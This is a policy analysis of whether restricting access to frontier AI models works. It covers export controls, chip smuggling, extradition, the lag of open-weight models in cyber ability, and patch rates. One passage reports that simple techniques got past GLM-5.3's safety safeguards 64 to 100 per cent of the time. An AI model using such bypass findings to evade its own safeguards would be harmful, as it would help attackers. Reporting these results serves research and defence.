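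For 18 days, defenders abroad could not use Fable to find weaknesses in their own systems, while attackers who relied on other models were unaffected. Foreign companies can prepare for another cutoff by finding out which of their tools call a restricted model and keeping a tested substitute ready. Greenberg Traurig gives similar advice to American companies because they also lost access.

The order also strengthened the case for doing without American models. RUSI mentions a British industry group that includes the arms maker BAE Systems and plans a "fully sovereign" frontier model, and a European Commission package to develop AI tools in Europe. Such plans take far longer than a week to prepare, so the order must have added to an existing worry. Singapore has taken a cheaper route by building its national programme on Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba.

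### The withdrawn rule on model weights

Export law fits model weights much better than it fits access to a model. A file of weights can cross a border, and whoever receives it has the whole model. The Harvard Law Review essay accepts that giving the weights to a foreign national is probably a "release" under export law.

In its last days, the Biden administration tried to control the export of model weights. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 created a new classification, 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with 10²⁶ or more computing operations, and required a licence to send them anywhere in the world (JD Supra). Open-weight models were exempt. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, calls this exemption perhaps ironic, but nobody can contain a file after its developer has published it.

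The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. The rule remained in the regulations for another 18 months, so companies had to judge for themselves how risky it was to ignore it, according to Pillsbury. BIS formally removed most of it, including 4E091, on 19 November 2026, Morrison Foerster reports.

The controls on barred users and forbidden end uses remain, and BIS could send another "is informed" letter. But the export list no longer has an entry for the weights of a frontier model, so a developer that wanted to store its weights in a Gulf data centre would face no standing licence requirement specific to the weights, although it might need a licence for the chips. Export law works best on files such as model weights, yet the American government dropped its general rule on them after using the same law to cut off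 a service.

### Renting chips from abroad

A company that cannot buy a restricted chip may be able to rent one over the internet. The U.S. Congress's *Remote Access Security Act* would let the Commerce Department control such access. It defines remote access as a foreign person's use of an item over a network from a different location, if the Commerce Secretary decides the use could seriously threaten national security or foreign policy. The access does not have to cross a border, so the definition could cover a foreign student in Boston who uses a computer in Virginia.

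The bill might also settle the argument about hosted models. If a model counts as an "item", a future secretary could repeat the June order with a much firmer legal basis. Mayer Brown infers from the bill that BIS lacks this power under present law, because Congress would hardly need to grant a power that BIS already had. The definition also includes access that results from negligence, although the bill would not lower the standard of proof for a criminal conviction. A cloud provider that never asked who its customers were could therefore be liable, which would give providers a strong reason to run proper KYC checks.

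The House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to The Lobby. It then went to the Senate Banking Committee, and the bill tracker PolicySoup still listed it there in August.

In June, Democrat Josh Gottheimer and Republican John Moolenaar introduced a milder bill, the Cloud Security Act. It would let cloud providers report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department (IANS, 2026, *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole*). Reporting would be voluntary, so a provider could choose not to report a customer that paid it well.

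BIS has meanwhile acted without Congress. Its rule of 19 November 2026, described in the section on ownership, requires a licence to export advanced chips that will go into a data centre serving large Chinese customers. Because the rule controls shipments of chips, BIS did not need to claim that renting out a chip counts as an export. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round the limits on shipments.

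A data centre needs a licence once it provides these customers with more than a set amount of computing power, roughly that of 760 Nvidia H100 chips. Operators can't avoid this by splitting the work among linked sites, and the rule also covers data centres that take on such customers later. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. BIS also added licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because it feared that buyers there would pass the chips on.

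Another rule depends on checks inside China. In January 2026 BIS set conditions for selling some advanced chips to Chinese buyers. One condition, published in the Federal Register, requires the buyer to run "rigorous" KYC checks to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. A Chinese company that found the Chinese military among its customers could not refuse to serve it, for the reasons Anthropic gave when it excluded Chinese-owned firms.

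None of these measures would trouble the fraud ring. It needs one chip for a few hours, and it can rent that almost anywhere.

### How many chips get through

Chips ought to be the easiest part of AI to control because they are expensive physical objects, a few companies make them, and customs officers can inspect shipments. The amount of chip smuggling is therefore a useful guide to the most that export control can achieve.

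Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought computing power equal to 660,000 H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent chance that the true figure lies between 290,000 and 1.6 million. Epoch AI used two methods. The first added up the chips that indictments and press investigations describe as diverted or missing, then adjusted for false reports and undetected smuggling, which gave a median of about 530,000. The second estimated sales inside China from the number of dealers and the size of their orders, which gave a median of about 700,000.

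The estimate is so uncertain because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. The reported cases come to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI considered detection rates from 80 per cent down to 10 per cent, which would put the true total anywhere from about 375,000 to 3 million, before any discount for chips that never reached China.

Most of the reported total comes from two cases that no court has decided. American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting servers worth $2.5 billion through a front company, although the indictment specifies only $510 million worth that reached China. The other case concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors. Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, but Epoch AI allows for the possibility that none of the missing processors went to China.

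Trade records suggest that the problem is large. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, but seldom by this much. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found far smaller amounts because it counted only chips named in documents. It found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips in about six months, most of which went to institutions with links to the government and the defence industry. C4ADS also traced the ownership of Megaspeed, which is registered in Singapore, and found beneficial owners who may have ties to China. A customer check that covered only the registered company would have missed them.

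Epoch AI's central estimate is that smuggled chips made up roughly a third of China's computing power for AI and about 3 per cent of the world's, which implies that China had about 9 per cent of the world's total. American controls are probably part of the reason China's share was so small, along with Beijing's own limits on some imports. Smuggled servers can also cost one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. The controls make computing power scarcer and more expensive for Chinese laboratories, which matters to a company training a frontier model, but a security ministry that needs a few dozen chips for surveillance can pay the higher price.

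Enforcement could improve if Congress approves BIS's request to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million. However, S&P Global reported in July that the bureau had added nobody to the Entity List since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008.

Stolen model weights would be harder to stop than chips, since they are not physical goods and leave no mismatch in the trade figures. Hosted access has one advantage over both, because the provider can still cut off a customer who obtained it by fraud.

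### Prosecuting people in other countries

Suppose the fraud ring's leader lives in Southeast Asia and has stolen the savings of a retired teacher in Ohio. American prosecutors first need jurisdiction, meaning American law must apply to what the leader did abroad. It usually does when the victim or the payment is in the United States. They would then charge the leader with fraud, because breaking a developer's terms of use is generally not a crime in itself.

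The evidence has to connect a person to an account. The developer's logs may do this, but they may be deleted too soon. Anthropic deletes unflagged data from its most capable models after 30 days. A review for President Obama in 2013 found that foreign governments waited about ten months on average for evidence they had requested from the United States. American investigators can require a provider to preserve records while a request is processed, but only if they know the records exist. A developer that bans an account for serious fraud should therefore save the evidence before anyone asks for it. The local police hold the rest of the proof, such as bank records and phones from the compound.

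Finally, the other country has to arrest the leader and hand him over. Most extradition treaties require the conduct to be a crime in both countries. Fraud is a crime everywhere, but the lender's treatment of anxious borrowers may be legal where it operates. Epoch AI notes that selling smuggled chips is not illegal within China, so an American indictment has little effect on a dealer who stays there. The interior ministry's officials are the least likely to be extradited, because they work for the government that would have to surrender them.

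A state shelters an offender when it refuses to extradite them and does not try them itself. Russia and China do not extradite their own citizens, but neither do France and, in most cases, Germany, which can try them at home instead. States shelter offenders for several reasons. Scam compounds pay rent, wages and bribes, and local officials may own a share. Some governments tolerate hackers who leave their own citizens alone and do occasional work for the state. Others distrust the requesting country and suspect a political motive, sometimes correctly.

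A country that has sheltered a suspect can suddenly give him up, though not always to the United States. In October 2025 American prosecutors charged Chen Zhi, chairman of the Prince Group, with running forced-labour scam compounds in Cambodia, and moved to seize bitcoin worth about $15 billion. The company denied wrongdoing. Cambodia arrested Chen in January 2026 and sent him to China, which had its own interest in the case. The prosecutors could pursue the bitcoin without Cambodia's help, but they needed that help to get custody of Chen.

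Offenders are more likely to be arrested if they travel abroad. The Russian hacker Roman Seleznev was arrested on holiday in the Maldives in 2014, and an American court sentenced him to 27 years in prison for stealing payment card data. He returned to Russia in a prisoner exchange in 2024.

Treaties can speed up the exchange of evidence. About 80 countries belong to the 2001 Budapest Convention on cybercrime, but Russia and China do not. A United Nations convention that the General Assembly adopted in December 2024 would require countries to help each other collect electronic evidence of any crime with a maximum sentence of at least four years. Human rights groups object that this could include crimes of opinion. For example, a government that punished insults to the head of state with five years in prison could use the convention to request a critic's conversations with a chatbot. Governments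 may refuse requests that they believe are political, and developers should be ready to challenge those that governments approve.

### International agreements

No international agreement specifies which customers developers must refuse. The Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996 comes closest. Its 42 members, including the United States, Russia and most of the EU, agree on lists of weapons and of civilian goods and technology with military uses. They added some surveillance and hacking tools in 2013. But Wassenaar is not a treaty, and each member decides whether to grant an export licence. Members report some refusals to each other, but any of them may still license a sale to a customer that another refused.

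The Wassenaar Arrangement's control lists were also written to cover transfers, so they have the same weakness as American export law. Changing them requires consensus, which lets Russia block additions, and China is not a member. In response, the United States and several allies have agreed on controls among themselves, as they did for some quantum and chip-making technology in 2024. They could do the same for model weights, but the United States would first have to restore the control it has just removed.

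The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security is newer and weaker. Six countries, including France and Canada, signed it on 9 November 2026 along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and promised to warn each other about serious incidents. A warning might help one developer recognise an offender whom another had banned. But the signatories set no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

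On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact", which Britain would pursue during its presidency of the G20 in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026) says the compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Customer checks are not on the list and would be hard to add, because the G20 works by consensus and includes China, Russia and Saudi Arabia. Those governments are unlikely to agree that developers should refuse to serve state security services, including their own, though they might accept a duty to refuse fraudsters.

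| Agreement | Members | Legally binding? | Duty to check or refuse customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wassenaar Arrangement | 42 countries, including Russia but not China | No; members use their own laws | Only through national licences for listed items |
| Paris Call | Six countries and ten companies | No | None |
| Manchester Compact | None yet | Not decided | None proposed |

An agreement can change how companies treat customers without being legally binding. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets the international standards against money laundering, cannot fine a country, but it publishes a list of countries with weak controls. Banks elsewhere then examine customers from those countries more closely, so the countries lose business. A similar body for AI could set minimum checks for the most dangerous access tiers and name the countries whose developers or resellers ignored them. It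 would need only a few members at first, since few countries have a frontier developer, but China would have to be one of them. It would also need to test compliance, because many of the firms in *Global Shell Games* did not follow the task force's standards even though they were supposed to.

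## Measuring whether restriction works when substitutes exist

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, but that number does not show how much harm the bans prevented. A banned user may open another account, buy access from a reseller or download an open-weight model. A refusal prevents harm only if the person cannot get equally good help elsewhere. Reviewers should therefore judge their work by the harm they prevent or delay.

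Suppose a developer refuses 100 attackers, each of whom would have used its model to do $1 million of damage a month. Of these, 40 get in through resellers. The other 60 switch to an open-weight model that lets each do $700,000 of damage a month, and after five months somebody publishes an open-weight model as good as the developer's. The refusals have prevented 60 × $0.3 million × 5 = $90 million of damage. A simple count that ignored resellers and substitutes would give $1.2 billion a year, more than ten times as much. The developer still has to compare the $90 million with the cost to honest customers it turned away by mistake.

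A ban can also make an offender harder to watch. If the scammers near Poipet had run an open-weight model on their own computers, OpenAI's investigators could not have read their messages.

### How far open-weight models trail

Researchers have made several estimates of how long open-weight models take to match the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used an index that puts models from different years on one scale. For each open-weight model, it identified the first day a publicly available closed model had reached the same score. The best open-weight model on 3 December was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot AI, with 337 points. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier.

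The gap was only 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November. It then grew daily because nobody published a better open-weight model. The 64 days matter more to a reviewer because that is how long closed developers could decide who used a model this capable. Raschka did not count private models, so some laboratories may have reached the same level earlier.

The gap is wider in cybersecurity. In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind on an index of cyber tests (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) gives the scores behind the estimate. Z.AI's GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model, scored 160, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4, released in March (157), and GPT-5.5, released in April (162). The estimate measures the gap from those releases to October,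 but Z.AI had released GLM-5.3 in August, so the gap at release was only four or five months. Some of the scores come from only a few tests.

GLM-5.3 also scored below the 165 points of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted to selected partners since April. By this measure, the restriction was still keeping a more capable model from attackers six months later.

In July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which reports its own tests. On 70 short tasks, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. In a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which AISI estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 matched a model almost seven months older. AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months through most of 2025, so open-weight models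 were catching up. But it warned that they might not reproduce the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in the spring.

An open-weight model now appears to have matched a restricted one. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported similar performance by the two models on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. Anthropic had released Mythos 5 to vetted partners on 9 June, and anyone could download Kimi's weights from 4 November. Vetting therefore kept this level of skill from general release for about five months.

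| Source | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability, best Chinese open-weight model | 64 days at release, 93 days on 3 December |
| Raschka | General ability, best American open-weight model | 175 days at release, 177 days on 3 December |
| Epoch AI | General ability, average since January 2026 | Four months |
| Barry | Cyber ability, October 2026 | Six to seven months |
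| AISI | Cyber ability, July 2026 | Four to seven months |
| AISI | Simulated attacks, Kimi K3.1 Pro against Mythos 5 | About five months between releases |

The measured gap between open-weight and frontier models depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put the gap at four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or not, so public scores may make open-weight models look closer to the frontier than they are.

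But open-weight models have advantages for an attacker that these scores don't measure. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in Anthropic's tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time but failed against Claude. Anthropic competes with GLM's developer, Z.AI, but AISI also found that safeguards hardly interfered with its tests of open-weight models. A long simulated attack also cost AISI less with open-weight models, at an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6. An attacker using a weaker but cheaper model can therefore afford many more attempts.

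### What defenders do with the time

A delay is most useful if defenders repair their systems before attackers get an equally good model. Suppose 1,000 systems have flaws that a restricted model can find, and defenders fix 40 per cent of the remaining ones each quarter. The share still exposed is then:

0.6^(months of delay ÷ 3)

Three months of denial leaves 600 systems (60 per cent) exposed, and six months leaves 360 (36 per cent). A delay of 64 days, like the one before Kimi's release, leaves about 70 per cent exposed. Each extra quarter protects fewer systems than the one before, with 240 protected in the second and 144 in the third.

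The 40 per cent is invented, but it is not far from the rate at which organisations patch publicly known flaws. *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (Poireault, 2026) reports a study by the credit-rating company Moody's, based on data from February 2026. Organisations took a median of 87 days to patch flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting, and 107 days for others. At a steady rate, they would patch about 52 per cent of the remaining exploited flaws and 45 per cent of the remaining others each quarter. In practice the rate probably slows, because some owners never update their systems.

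Flaws that AI discovers take longer to fix, because someone has to confirm and report them, then write a repair, before anyone can install it. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws found in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that in November the security company VulnCheck counted 217 entries marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. By that count, maintainers had fixed about 4 per cent of the flaws they knew about.

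The true share of findings repaired is probably higher. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) compared VulnCheck's figures with Anthropic's dashboard, where Anthropic (2026) counted 629 repairs among 5,087 reported findings, or about 12 per cent. The ledger seems to lag behind Anthropic's count. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) found only 15 more entries marked as fixed between early September and early November. Over the same period, Anthropic's wider count rose by 208, from the 421 that Garrity (2026) recorded in September in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. KIberblick adds that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco may repair their own products without any entry appearing in the ledger. VulnCheck sells data on software flaws, so it has some interest in a critical verdict.

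Neither percentage shows how fast flaws are repaired, because many of the reports are recent. An older count gives an upper limit. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) shows that by 22 May Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and knew of 97 repairs. Even if all 629 repairs known by 2 November were to flaws in that group, maintainers had fixed only 39 per cent of them after more than five months. That is at most about 24 per cent a quarter, unless Anthropic missed many repairs.

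At a repair rate of 24 per cent a quarter, 76 per cent of the flaws remain unrepaired after three months of denial, and about 57 per cent after six. Users then have to install each repair. Raising the rate to 40 per cent would achieve almost as much in three months as the slower rate does in six. Funding maintainers may therefore be a better investment than a stricter customer check, at least for open-source software.

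Human review is the main constraint. By October Anthropic had found more than 29,000 possible flaws but had reviewed only about 6,000 by hand, according to its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). Anthropic now lets maintainers ask for unreviewed reports, which moves much of the checking to them. Poireault writes that the maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, examined 34 reports from Anthropic and found that 19 described no vulnerability and six described real vulnerabilities of low severity.

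AI can both find and repair software flaws, but it has been less reliable at repairing them. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six serious and complicated flaws. They counted a repair as successful only if it closed every known route of attack without wrongly changing how the program worked. Both models had low success rates, though the flaws were deliberately hard and newer models may do better.

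A published repair can also help attackers before it protects anyone, because it shows where the flaw was. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) found in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* that GLM-5.3 could build working exploits from Firefox repairs before users received them, for about $1,000 each. Software makers therefore need to shorten the time between publishing a repair and delivering it.

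It is hard to tell how many attacks the restrictions have delayed so far. Of the 442 flaws in public catalogues credited to Anthropic, VulnCheck knew of only two that attackers had exploited. Perhaps defenders repaired the others in time, or attackers had easier targets. Townsend (2026) reports in *High-Severity Flaws Exploited in Three Days as Ransomware Dominates Q3* that the security company Rapid7 saw AI in 8 per cent of the incidents it tracked. Investigators cannot always tell when an attacker has used AI, so the real share may be higher. But if most attackers do well enough without AI, even a perfect restriction would leave most attacks unaffected.

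### Where older models are good enough

The fraud ring from the first section does not need this year's best model, because older ones also write fluent messages. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an estimate from August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year. The ring can therefore run a model roughly as capable as last year's best on a computer that costs a few thousand dollars, and delaying its access to a better one by six months would protect very few victims.

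Banning a fraud ring may still reduce losses even if the ring can find a substitute. Suppose it takes $10,000 a day from victims and needs three days to replace a banned account. The ban prevents up to $30,000 of losses, though the ring may later take some of that money from the same people. If the ring can replace the account in an hour, the ban prevents almost nothing. For fraud, reviewers should therefore measure how long a ban interrupts an operation and whether the evidence they collect helps a bank or the police stop it.

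The lender gains even less from a frontier model. Software could sort messages by emotional tone long before modern language models, so a lender that loses its account can switch to an older tool. Borrowers depend mainly on consumer law and the regulators who enforce it for protection.

If Anthropic had refused the consultant who built Mali's surveillance platform, the consultant would have needed another coding model. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) concludes that open models handle tasks of under eight hours as well as closed ones do. Mozilla promotes open-source software and so has an interest in this conclusion, but if it holds, it suggests that a patient developer could build such a platform without a frontier model by splitting the work into shorter tasks.

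A delay can prevent harm completely when the harm depends on a date. The Chinese state security officer who wanted the route of a march in Vancouver needed it before the march. An operator trying to flood an election with fake posts gains nothing from a model that arrives a week after the vote. When the harm has no such deadline, delay does little for people whose own government is watching them, because they have no patch to install in the meantime.

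A developer may refuse a ministry simply because it does not want to take part in repression. That can be a good reason even if the ministry uses another model the next day, but the developer should not count the refusal as harm prevented.

### Hardening society instead of denying access

Some researchers think governments should put most of their effort into making society harder to harm. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor prefer this approach, which they call resilience, to "nonproliferation", or keeping powerful AI in few hands. As models become cheaper to build, a government has to control more developers to limit access. Limits also concentrate power in the companies that remain and make everyone dependent on the same few systems.

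Narayanan and Kapoor would place most defences at the point of attack. For example, an email filter can check a message's links and sender address regardless of which model wrote the message. This argument is persuasive for fraud, where the substitutes are already good enough.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, a 2024 paper by Jamie Bernardi and colleagues, sorts adaptation measures into those that avoid a harmful use, defend against it or remedy the damage. To address an AI-assisted attack on a power grid, for example, a government might deter the attackers, strengthen the network and prepare to restore electricity quickly. Bernardi and colleagues present adaptation as a complement to controls on AI. They expect controls to become less practical as more developers become able to build advanced models.

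In June 2026 the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned organisations to prepare for faster and larger attacks. Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* interprets the warning as an admission that governments can no longer keep the capabilities behind such attacks from malicious users. If so, deciding who may use Mythos takes time away from repairing networks.

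The main reply is that denying access allows time for hardening. Helen Toner, a policy researcher, made this case in 2025 with the idea of an "adaptation buffer", the period between when a dangerous capability first appears and when it becomes widely available. She argued that governments should expect the capability to spread and use the buffer to prepare. AISI likewise describes the gap in cyber ability as time for defenders to prepare. Fasano and colleagues argue that restricting Mythos Preview gave Project Glasswing's partners a head start in finding flaws.

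The repair figures weaken this reply, since finding a flaw doesn't protect a defender until somebody fixes it. Governments have also wasted some of the time. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that infighting in Washington and confusion over how to measure AI risk were slowing preparations. A restriction that excludes honest defenders, as the order against Fable 5 did, also wastes time.

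The value of a delay depends largely on how long hardening takes. A bank can update its servers within a few months, so a delay of five or six months helps. Replacing old control systems in a power network can take many years. Preparing for an unfamiliar virus may also take years, because it requires better detection, stocks of protective equipment and factories that can switch quickly to a new vaccine. Six months covers only a small part of that work, so controls in biology would need to last much longer, and they cannot if someone publishes the weights of an equally capable model.

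For cyber attacks, the case for restriction is strongest where defenders already have the staff to act on what they find. Reviewers could make restriction more effective by prioritising early access for organisations that can repair widely used software, and by asking them to report how quickly they repair it.

### What an auditor could measure

The six companies that signed the White House's commitments in September have agreed to hire external auditors. An auditor could combine several measures to test whether customer restrictions work, though a developer could improve its results on any one of them without preventing more harm.

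The auditor could begin by submitting test applications from invented customers, as researchers did when they posed as buyers of anonymous companies. If a developer admits five of 50 bad test applicants, the best estimate is that it admits 10 per cent of such applicants, but the sample is so small that the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 3 to 22 per cent. If it admits none of the 50, the true rate could still be as high as 6 per cent. The test also covers only the disguises that the auditor thought of. A developer could get a perfect result by refusing everyone, so the auditor should include honest applicants with unusual paperwork.

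Another useful measure is the time between an offender's first misuse and the developer's response. But the developer can calculate it only for offenders it has caught, so the average can rise when monitoring improves. Suppose a developer catches 40 careless offenders after three days each, then improves its monitoring and also catches 20 careful ones after 60 days each. The average rises from three days to 22. An auditor can avoid this problem by having approved testers imitate misuse from a known starting date and counting the cases that the developer never notices.

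Counting repeat offenders shows whether bans last. The operator of the life-science platform described earlier, for example, came back within days of a ban. But a developer can count only the offenders it recognises, so the number will rise if it gets better at linking accounts and fall if offenders get better at disguise or move to a competitor. The auditor should therefore compare results across several developers and check a sample of new accounts by hand.

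Wrongful refusals are the main harm from restriction. The blind second review of refused applications suggested earlier would estimate how common they are, but it would miss people who never applied. A small security firm may not apply if it expects to be refused, so the auditor should also survey organisations that would qualify but have not applied.

An auditor could also track the price of illicit access. If restrictions make access scarce, unofficial sellers should be able to charge more, as server smugglers do in China. But sellers who use stolen accounts pay nothing for the model and may charge very little. Some sellers deliver a weaker model than they advertise, so the auditor would have to test what they provide. A falling price is especially hard to interpret, because it might mean that access is leaking or that buyers have switched to a free open-weight model.

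These measures reflect harm better than a count of bans does, but none shows what would have happened without the restriction. A developer could find out more by introducing a new check for a randomly chosen half of its applicants, then comparing confirmed misuse in the two groups a few months later. This would be reasonable for ordinary access, where developers already admit most people with few checks, but reckless for a tier that includes exploit development. The developer would also need to ask security companies and other providers what the people it refused did next, since someone who committed the same fraud with another model would otherwise be counted as a success.

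### Evidence from banking

Banks have checked their customers for decades, but the value of doing so is still disputed. In 2011 the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated that authorities seized less than 1 per cent, and probably about 0.2 per cent, of the money criminals laundered through the financial system. Europol, the EU's police agency, estimated in 2016 that European countries confiscated about 1.1 per cent of criminal profits. Ronald Pol's *Anti-money laundering: The world's least effective policy experiment?* (2020) estimated that the effect on criminal finances was less than 0.1 per cent and that compliance cost more than a hundred times what authorities recovered.

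All these percentages depend on estimates of total criminal income, which nobody can observe. Estimates of cost are also uncertain, and some come from companies that sell compliance services. More fundamentally, seized money measures only part of the benefit. Checks may deter some criminals from using banks, and payment records help convict others whose money is never found.

Evidence on how much the police use banks' reports is mixed too. The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large American banks, studied 19 of its members in 2017. These banks reviewed about 16 million alerts and sent the government 640,000 reports of suspicious activity. At the median bank, 4 per cent of the reports led to a follow-up from law enforcement. But when the US Government Accountability Office surveyed staff at six federal law enforcement agencies, more than 72 per cent said they had used such reports in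 investigations between 2015 and 2018. Both figures can be right, because investigators can search the reports without contacting the bank.

Banks' experience suggests that a compliance system can produce enormous numbers of alerts for years without anyone learning how much crime it prevents. AI developers can still avoid this if they collect evidence on outcomes while their compliance systems are new. They also face a harder problem than banks, because a gang usually needs a financial institution at some point to move millions of dollars into property but can generate scam messages with a model run at home. KYC checks should therefore prevent less harm when applied to ordinary AI services than to the few capabilities that nobody can yet download.

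Early expert opinion on KYC for AI is now mainly of historical interest. In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), Risto Uuk and colleagues asked 76 experts in fields such as AI safety, critical infrastructure and weapons of mass destruction to assess 27 measures, including KYC checks. The experts considered a broad range of the measures effective and technically feasible, especially reporting incidents and sharing security information, outside audits before release, and pre-release risk assessments. The survey took place more than a year before Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to vetted partners, so the experts had no evidence of how long customer checks could keep a capability like that from attackers.
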